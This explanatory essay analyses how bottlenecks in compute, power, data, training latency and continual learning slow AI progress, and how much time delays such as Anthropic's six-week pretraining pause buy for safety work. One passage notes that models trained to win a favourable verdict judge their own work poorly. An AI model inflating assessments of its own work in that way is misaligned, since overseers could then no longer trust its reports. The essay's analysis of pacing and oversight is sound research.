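# Which AI capability bottlenecks buy the most time for safety work

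## What limits AI progress

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on text, code and images. They can write, reason, program and operate other software. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Building a better model takes chips, electricity, data, new methods, skilled researchers, a great deal of money and a way to teach it things that today's models cannot do. A shortage of any of these slows progress, and people who fear that AI is outrunning safety work have reason to welcome the delay. How long the delay lasts depends partly on which stage of a model's development the shortage affects.

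### How developers make and run a model

Pretraining comes first. The developer feeds a network a very large body of text and other data and has it guess, over and over, what comes next. Each guess concerns one token, a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of guesses a training program adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that later guesses come out a little better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average over all the tokens in a test text:

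loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives a score of 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the field's other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to lower this loss.

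In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, coding and behaving like a helpful, honest assistant among the skills a model learns at this stage. The gains can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning.

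For some years this second stage produced most of the progress, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's loss figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Then pretraining began to improve faster again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fits a line with one bend to the same figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement. If the bend is real, pretraining looked exhausted and then sped up within a few months, which is a reason to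 be careful about calling any one stage the limit.

The last stage is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. More computing also improves results here, because a model can spend longer on a problem or try it several ways. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of method for doing this. One kind stops helping once a task gets more computing than any task got in training, while the newer kind keeps helping well past that point. With the newer kind, anyone with more chips can get more out of a model even after its training ends.

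AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing work needed to train and run a model, and it requires chips and electricity. It is usually measured in arithmetic operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2e25 of them (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). Better algorithms and better data both reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. To compare their effects, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe, which includes the algorithms, and each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs were about two million times smaller than GPT-4, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

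Money pays for the other inputs to AI progress. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Bottlenecks and brakes

A bottleneck is an input or ability whose shortage limits how fast AI capability grows. Some bottlenecks start to slow progress only later, or only after something else has eased. A brake is a bottleneck that is slowing progress now, so that easing it alone would speed progress up. For a developer with a hall full of chips and no connection to the grid, electricity is the brake. More chips would not help until the power arrives, but after that, a shortage of chips might become the brake.

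Usually the matter is less clear-cut, because developers can partly substitute one input for another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula, borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour means people, or AI systems doing people's work, and research compute is the compute a developer uses for experiments and training. Under this formula, doubling compute alone speeds up progress by 37 percent, while doubling labour alone speeds it up by 46 percent. Both therefore limit progress at the same time, and the useful question is how strongly each does so.

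AI bottlenecks are either scarce inputs or missing abilities. Scarce inputs, such as data, chips and power, already exist, but developers need more of them. Someone has to build a factory or a power station, and outsiders can often see the construction. Missing abilities are things that current models do poorly, however many are run. The standard examples are continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release without being retrained by its developer, and long tasks, on which small errors accumulate. Developing a missing ability may take a decade, or someone may have the necessary idea next month.

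Limits on compute and gaps in AI capabilities are connected. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, interviewed experts about what stood between current systems and the automation of most intellectual work. Its paper *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* covers tasks whose results are hard to check, long tasks, messy environments, unreliability, poor adaptation to particular jobs and a lack of original insight. Much of the progress on these had come from adding compute, and UK AISI left open how much of the remaining progress would need new research. To the extent that more compute would close these gaps, a chip shortage also holds back the missing capabilities. UK AISI mostly interviewed people who expect current methods to be enough once scaled up, so its list is tilted toward that view.

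The extra time would be for safety work. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. Testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before and after release. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a network to learn how it produces its outputs. Security staff protect models from theft and try to keep AI agents within the limits people set. Safety work also includes laws, technical standards, outside inspection and agreements between companies or states, which take longer. Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at release and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less harm. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth.

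### Epoch AI's 2024 study

The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a study in August 2024 of whether physical limits would stop that growth before 2030. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would permit, counting chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading model at the time.

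| Constraint | Epoch's assumption for 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, network of US data centres | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency wall | runs of up to nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 |

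Taking the constraints together, Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 operations would be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and a similar increase to the one between GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote shaky paragraphs, and GPT-4. Continuing the earlier trend would give about the same figure, since the largest runs of 2024 used around 5e25 operations and six more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by 4,096.

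Epoch thought power would limit training runs first and chips second. Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 operations and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2e29 operations is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power requirement by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. Epoch also thought power supply was more flexible than chip supply, because the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and could expand a great deal with three to five years' notice. Data was the most uncertain constraint by a wide margin.

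The latency wall needs more explanation, because buying more chips does not remove it. A training program works through its data in batches. It can spread the examples in one batch over thousands of chips, but it has to finish the batch and update the parameters before it starts the next. There is a queue inside each batch as well. A network consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before, first on the way forward to a prediction and then on the way back, when the program works out how to change each parameter. So a run can never be shorter than

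(training tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × number of layers × minimum delay per layer

Epoch estimated the delay for one matrix multiplication at 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for passing results between chips in the same server. Each layer takes four multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, or about 110 microseconds in total. This hardly mattered for the models of 2024. But larger models have more layers and, by the usual rule of thumb, need proportionally more data, so the total delay grows with both. With 120 microseconds per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in nine months has 700 trillion parameters and takes 6e31 operations. That training run would process more than 200 million batches at about a tenth of a second each. Including traffic between servers raises the delay per layer to about 400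 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7e30 operations.

Larger batches help with the latency wall only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra examples in a batch teach the model very little more. Engineers could also rewire their clusters, put more chips in each server or design networks with fewer layers. Even the low end of Epoch's range for the latency wall is fifteen times the compute of the 2e29 FLOP run, so latency would not constrain a run of that size.

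### What the 2025 report changed

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that growth in compute would probably continue to 2030, with no single compelling reason for it to stop. Its estimate for the largest training run barely changed, at about 1e29 FLOP. The short version, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and looks solvable after that. Data had become less of a worry because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had shown that developers can use compute to generate useful training material.

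A training cluster on this scale would cost more than $100 billion. Epoch considered a loss of investor support one of the most credible reasons the trend might break, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over a substantial part of AI research.

Epoch later saw tentative signs that training runs had settled at around two months, whereas the 2024 power estimate had assumed they would keep getting longer. For the same total compute, a shorter run needs more chips and more electricity at once. It also lowers the ceiling set by the latency wall. At a fixed batch size, the formula above implies that cutting a run from nine months to two lowers that ceiling roughly tenfold.

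Both studies assume that compute sets the pace of AI progress. Epoch defended this assumption in 2025 by arguing that the best new algorithms are mostly ways of using more compute, but acknowledged that capabilities could improve faster if compute turned out not to be the bottleneck. Later evidence casts doubt on the assumption. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 operations to train. The fourfold trend would have put the largest runs of 2026 at about 8e26.

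According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he still calls compute an important foundation. A company can keep its final training runs modest while spending heavily on the experiments that make them so efficient. But the disclosure is evidence against reading Epoch's figures as a timetable for capability, because they estimate how large a run the world could support, and models have been getting better without runs of that size.

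### Capability in December 2026

Progress has sped up since those studies were done. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. AP (2026), citing a METR assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, partly because AI now does much of the research work. Outsiders cannot fully check that number because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

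AI systems have overcome several limits that experts took seriously in 2025. Most of the people the UK institute interviewed named the lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. Epoch gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which more compute had so far brought little improvement, though it thought AI could plausibly manage it before 2030. AI systems did so in 2026, and some of the theorems were famous open problems. AI systems can now do difficult mathematics, complete well-specified programming tasks and produce new ideas. They still lack the ability to learn from experience after release, work dependably over very long tasks and exercise good judgement where nobody can easily check the answer.

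## How to measure the time a bottleneck buys

The time a bottleneck buys is how much later a given capability arrives because of it. This is usually less than the time the bottleneck lasts, because most bottlenecks slow progress without stopping it, and developers often make up some of the delay once the bottleneck ends.

Count progress in months, where one month of progress is what developers would achieve in a month without the bottleneck. Suppose the bottleneck lasts for a period L and cuts the rate of progress to a fraction r of normal. Developers then make rL of progress instead of L, which puts them behind by

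L(1 − r)

If progress then returns to its normal rate, they stay that far behind, and everything they build afterwards comes that much later. If they instead work at g times the normal rate for a period M, they win back M(g − 1):

time bought = L(1 − r) − M(g − 1)

Halving the rate of progress for 12 months causes a delay of 12 × 0.5 = 6 months. Six months at 1.5 times the normal rate then recovers 6 × 0.5 = 3 months, leaving a net delay of 3 months. Another six months at that rate would eliminate the delay.

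The answer depends on which capability one has in mind. In the same example, some capabilities come six months late and others only three:

| Month due without the bottleneck | Month it arrives | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 24 | 27 | 3 |

The formula assumes a steady normal rate, but AI progress has been speeding up. A speed-up shortens the delay from a bottleneck if it arrives on its own schedule, but not if it depends on AI's own progress. Suppose a bottleneck halves progress for a year, leaving developers six months behind, and research would otherwise double in speed at the end of that year. If the doubling comes from a data centre that opens in month 12 regardless, developers can cover the missing ground in three months at the new speed, so the bottleneck buys only three months. If the doubling comes from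 models that have become good enough to help with research, the bottleneck has held those models back too. The doubling and everything after it then come six months late, so the bottleneck still buys the full six months.

### Overhang and catching up

Developers can catch up quickly after a limit ends if they have an overhang, meaning a stock of useful chips, ideas or data that built up unused while the limit held. OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested that developers agree not to push pretraining loss below a certain level until they can understand and monitor their models better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how an overhang would build up under such an agreement. Researchers would still have reason to look for better training methods, but they could not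 use them in a new frontier model. If the companies later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, a company could apply all those methods at once and return to something close to the original trend. The methods could also leak to a rival that never accepted the limit.

Larsen and colleagues think almost every way of slowing AI down has this problem. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back. A company that waits before using a new model in its own research already has the finished model. The stock can get very large under a long agreement between countries, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls the idle compute "dry tinder" for a very fast run-up in capability if the agreement collapses. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes delaying the use of a finished model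 while the next one trains, partly because halting training would leave better algorithms unused.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on pretraining loss even though it could create an overhang. The slowdown would be bad on balance only if the faster progress afterward did more harm than the extra time did good, which depends on how much later time is worth compared with earlier time. That faster progress might also never happen, because the limit could stay in place or be lifted slowly.

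Progress can also be slower after a pause than it was before. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post against pausing, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress currently depends on investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would scare off investors, leaving only the slow long-run improvement of chips to drive progress. If so, g in the formula would fall below 1, and the time bought would keep growing after the pause ended. The argument has some force for a long halt across the industry, since Epoch also thought a loss of investor support could break the growth in compute. A few weeks' delay at one company seems unlikely to have that effect.

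### When several bottlenecks apply at once

Suppose two bottlenecks block a capability, and one would ease in two years and the other in four. Because they ease in parallel, together they delay the capability by four years, not the six you would get by adding them.

Suppose one bottleneck will ease in two years and another in four. If a capability needs both to ease, it arrives in year four. A breakthrough tomorrow on the two-year bottleneck would not change that date, but one on the four-year bottleneck would bring it forward to year two. Measured separately, the two-year bottleneck therefore buys no time and the four-year bottleneck buys two years, although together they buy four.

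Sometimes either route is enough. An assistant that gets better at a particular job might learn as it works, or its developer might retrain it every week. The capability then arrives when the first route opens, in year two, and the four-year bottleneck buys no time. Keeping the two-year bottleneck in place for ten years would delay the capability by only two years, because the other route opens in year four.

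Uncertainty about when bottlenecks will ease widens the gap between capabilities that need every bottleneck to ease and those that need just one to. If two bottlenecks are each equally likely to ease in year two or year four, independently of each other, each eases in year three on average. A capability that needs both to ease has a three-in-four chance of arriving in year four, so it arrives after 3.5 years on average. If either is enough, the average is 2.5 years. If five such bottlenecks all have to ease, it is 3.9 years. An estimate based on a single bottleneck will therefore be too early if the capability needs them all to ease and too late if any one is enough. The effect is weaker when the same thing would ease several bottlenecks together, as more compute might.

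Many real cases fall in between, because inputs partly replace each other, as compute and labour do in Tadepalli's formula for research.

Rival developers are also alternative routes to a capability. If one company slows down, the capability arrives when the next company reaches it. The routes are not fully separate, though, because followers learn from leaders. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American researchers discovered.

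### What to ask of each bottleneck

The first step in measuring the time a bottleneck buys is to check whether it is slowing AI progress today. If it is not, r is 1 and the bottleneck buys no time at present, however hard it would be to remove.

How soon it could ease gives L, which is easier to estimate for a scarce input than for a missing ability.

Developers can regain more of the lost progress when a bottleneck eases suddenly than when it eases gradually. Power stations and chip factories open one at a time, and developers can use most of the new capacity as it arrives. A new training method can spread through a company in weeks and run on chips the company bought while the method was missing. A missing ability can therefore hold progress back for years and still leave little extra time to prepare for what comes after it.

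It also matters whether anyone outside the company would know that a bottleneck was about to ease, because governments and safety researchers can plan around a delay only if they have some idea when it will end. A recent speed-up surprised even people who follow AI progress for a living, and much of the evidence for it was inside one company. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive of the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 percent.

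### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

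Anthropic's delay covers pretraining and leaves the rest of its research and development running, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). However, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to work on alignment and other safeguards, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

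The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

By the formula, a loss of two to three days over those six weeks (42 days) means that progress ran at 93 to 95 percent of its normal speed, if developers regained nothing afterwards. A complete stop would have delayed progress by the full 42 days before any catching up.

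Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while two to three days is how much later a level of capability arrives. The second figure is smaller because there are other ways to reach that level. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models with reinforcement learning, and the run can use whatever they have found when it starts in January. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one of them into a superhuman AI researcher, by which they mean an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one. If they are right, delaying a pretraining run barely slows capability progress. For security, the full six weeks still count, because Anthropic has that much longer to prepare protections for the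 new weights before they exist.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that any real slowdown has to reduce an input to AI development or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Delaying the start of one training run does little of either. They roughly estimate that limiting work on new capabilities to 15 percent of a company's compute would buy about a year. Even a 14-day wait before using each new model for research would do more than delaying one run, because it applies to every new model and leaves weaker models doing the research. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model on the 14-day wait and found that it would delay superintelligence, a later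 milestone, by 37 days.

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how research speeds up as AI does more of it. It places milestones such as the full automation of coding at particular levels of effective compute. In the earlier models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews, effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so better methods count like extra chips. As AI takes over more of the research, software improves faster and the next milestone comes sooner. The supply of compute does not respond to this faster research. ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, explains in *AI Takeoff* that compute simply grows by about 180 percent a year. Like the data centre that opens in month 12 regardless, new chips keep arriving during a delay, which shortens the delay.

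Some of the assumptions are shaky. The group first estimated when coding would be automated by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

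The model also assumes that AI's research taste, the skill of choosing and judging experiments, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin reduced this to half a standard deviation for one part of the skill, judging whether a good test result reflects real value. That change alone moved the forecast arrival of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. An error like this affects the forecasts both with and without a delay, so it partly cancels out and matters less for the length of the delay than for the arrival date.

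The estimate could also be too low because pretraining matters more than it used to. If the bend in OpenAI's loss figures is real, six weeks of pretraining progress at the recent pace would have taken around ten months at the earlier one. If Anthropic's pretraining has sped up in the same way and is driving its current progress, a late run delays that progress by more than a few days. Moving more than 100 people to safety work also leaves fewer people working on capabilities, and Lifland's figure covers only the late training run. Anthropic also said "at least" six weeks. Even so, five times Lifland's estimate would be only 10 to 15 days.

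Competition limits how much time a delay at one company buys. If Anthropic was going to reach dangerous capabilities first, its delay buys the world at most the length of its lead over the next company. If another company was going to get there first, the delay buys no time unless that company also slows down or was relying on Anthropic's work.

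## Learning on the job

A missing ability can hold back every AI company at once, whereas a rival can overtake a company that slows down alone. The missing ability people name most often is continual learning. A bookkeeper who joins a firm in January is far more useful by June, but an AI model doesn't improve with experience by itself, because developers freeze its weights before they release it.

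### What counts as continual learning

Suppose an AI assistant keeps a firm's books, and a manager tells it to record travel costs under the client's name. The instruction stays in the context window, the text the model can process at once, and the assistant follows it until the conversation ends or grows too long. The assistant could also save the rule in a file and read it next time. If the rule is in the firm's manual, a search of the firm's documents may find it. Or the developer could collect records of many such conversations and train the next version of the model on them.

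The first three methods don't change the model's weights. Retraining does, but months later, and the model learns from the correction only if the developer keeps that lesson among millions of others. With continual learning, the correction itself would soon make the assistant lastingly better. The line between the two is blurry, since retraining every night would be close to continual learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a 2026 comparison of eight methods, defines the term more broadly, as growing more competent while the world changes. That definition also covers notes and instructions, and most of the dispute is about whether those are enough.

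### Why it is hard

A network keeps all its skills in the same parameters, and when it trains on bookkeeping, the updates don't take into account their effect on its French. Ordinary training mixes all the subjects together, so a change that harms French causes errors a few batches later and training reverses it. An assistant learning on the job may train only on bookkeeping for days. Without French examples to correct the damage, its French decays, as do its other unused skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

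Models that learn from example answers start losing general abilities after some hundreds of small updates, according to Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten. He said reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights much less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. O'Neill was speaking on a panel in September 2026, which 张 covered in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news report. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep training new base models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees that the problem is fundamental, and calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded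 a company to build agents that learn continuously.

Models also get little useful feedback on the job. A customer who dislikes an answer often just leaves, and one who complains rarely explains which of fifty steps went wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher quoted in thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, especially once training rewards them for a favourable verdict. He also thinks they learn less from each example. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3e23 operations in a lifetime, which would mean GPT-4's training used nearly 70 lifetimes' worth of computation.

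Giving each user a separate set of weights would also use chips less efficiently. To produce a word, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve thousands of conversations if they all use the same weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 conversations at once to use its chips fully. Someone running a private version alone might need over 100 times as much computing per answer. A large company with thousands of busy agents could use the chips fully by itself.

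Training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each customer takes fewer resources and leaves the shared weights unchanged. But *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) warns that training a model's weights on a particular text often harms its general ability to follow instructions, and that switching between many adapters is resource-intensive.

### Patel's argument

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made continual learning the centre of a long argument about AI timelines. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model perfectly. He rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people.

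He thinks employees are valuable mainly for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and only secondarily for their raw intelligence. His video editors got good by noticing what he and the audience liked. A model can do something similar within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs for it, its next suggestion was usually decent, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

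The argument also depends on the claim that nothing available can replace this kind of learning. Patel compares writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student at the first mistake and giving written notes about it to the next, who has never played. Summaries also lose information. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard for, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

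Developers can train a model for a particular skill, but Patel's second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that jobs involve too many such skills to train for each one. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that it makes no sense to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task, and that people are worth hiring because they don't need this.

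If this is right, AI's usefulness will lag behind its test scores, because tests measure what a model can do when it starts a job, while employers pay mostly for what workers can do after months of learning. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. In December he expected the labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

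The December essay also cites the laboratories' spending on practice environments that teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets. It argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on their own. This is the weakest part of the case because, as Patel concedes, teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

### Would solving it take long?

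Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepted most of the June essay but disputed how much delay it implied. He gave a 50% chance of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He argued that once AI can do the programming in AI research, new methods will arrive much faster, so an idea that seems due in 2032 will come earlier. A reply posted under the December essay roughly estimated that five to fifteen years of remaining research might shrink to one to three.

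The search for a better learning method may not require researchers who can learn as a child does, because they can run thousands of experiments and keep whatever scores best. This is a possible answer to Patel, who reasonably asks how a million automated researchers without that ability would solve a problem that has defeated people for decades.

By November 2026 Patel had largely changed his mind. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. He was persuaded by progress in mathematics, where an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Such systems still show little sign of asking deep new questions, but Patel thinks AI research rewards this kind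 of persistent search even more than mathematics does, because a laboratory needs a method that works, even without a theory to explain it. He still maintains, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that the missing learning abilities make models less productive. The two views are compatible because the gap can slow work in general without slowing the research that would close it.

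Kokotajlo has moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, who debated him there, sees about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

### Are notes and long contexts enough?

In the post that includes Greenblatt's comments, Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up on the substitutes too early. If a few corrected paragraphs teach a model someone's style, a user can start every session with a collection of them. If a summary drops the reason for an improvement, the user can put the reason in a code comment. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, similarly argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation can replace changing the weights.

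A small piece of evidence comes from Patel's own show. The page for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) carries a sponsor's message about an AI tool his team uses. The tool reads the transcript of a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences, and sends him its best candidates for clips. Picking clips was one of the jobs he had scored five out of ten, and a file of preferences is the sort of substitute he had considered too crude. However, the message is an advertisement, and he still employs editors.

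Amodei argued that AI might not need continual learning in an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that training on a broad range of tasks produces skills that carry over to new ones, and that a context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He described learning within a context as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. He thought broad training and long contexts together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and was more confident that they would bring in trillions of dollars. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

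His best evidence came from programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model reads it into its context and starts work. Unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he heard about Claude Code. Patel objected that programmers are unusual in writing so much down. I think the two mainly disagree about how much of what an experienced worker knows is written down, or could be.

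Context length is another obstacle. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown little since GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens in 2023, and that people report worse answers when they fill a very long one. Amodei called this an engineering problem. The chips' memory has to hold the model's results for every earlier token, and developers have to train the model at the context lengths they plan to offer.

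### What the experiments found

The simplest method leaves the model's weights frozen and improves its notes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with about 700 policy documents to search. Each model attempted every task four times. After an attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short "when this happens, do that" rule, which it could look up later. In one version, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

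With only the verdict as feedback, Mistral Large, an openly available model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without notes. With corrections, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never managed unaided. Corrections raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. These are big gains, but the models were retrying tasks whose solutions they had sometimes already seen, and the feedback was never wrong. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that sells the memory system.

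Test-time training goes further and changes the model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model predicts each next token of the text and makes small updates to its weights based on its errors, so the weights come to hold a compressed version of what it has read. Earlier training chooses starting weights from which the model learns well in this way. Reading speed doesn't depend on how much text came before. At 128,000 tokens, the method ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard model that looks back over the whole text, and it predicted the text at least as well. This makes it a good way to handle long documents, but the results don't yet show that a model can accumulate skills from one job to the next.

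*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the 2026 comparison of eight methods, tested that more directly. It took one small model, Qwen3-8B, through three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, financial questions and biology. Rewriting the model's instructions after each stage raised its finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain vanished once it moved on to biology. Self-distillation did best, and was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above where they began. In this method, the model learns the new subject while a copy from the previous stage acts as a teacher, and training penalises answers that stray far from the teacher's.

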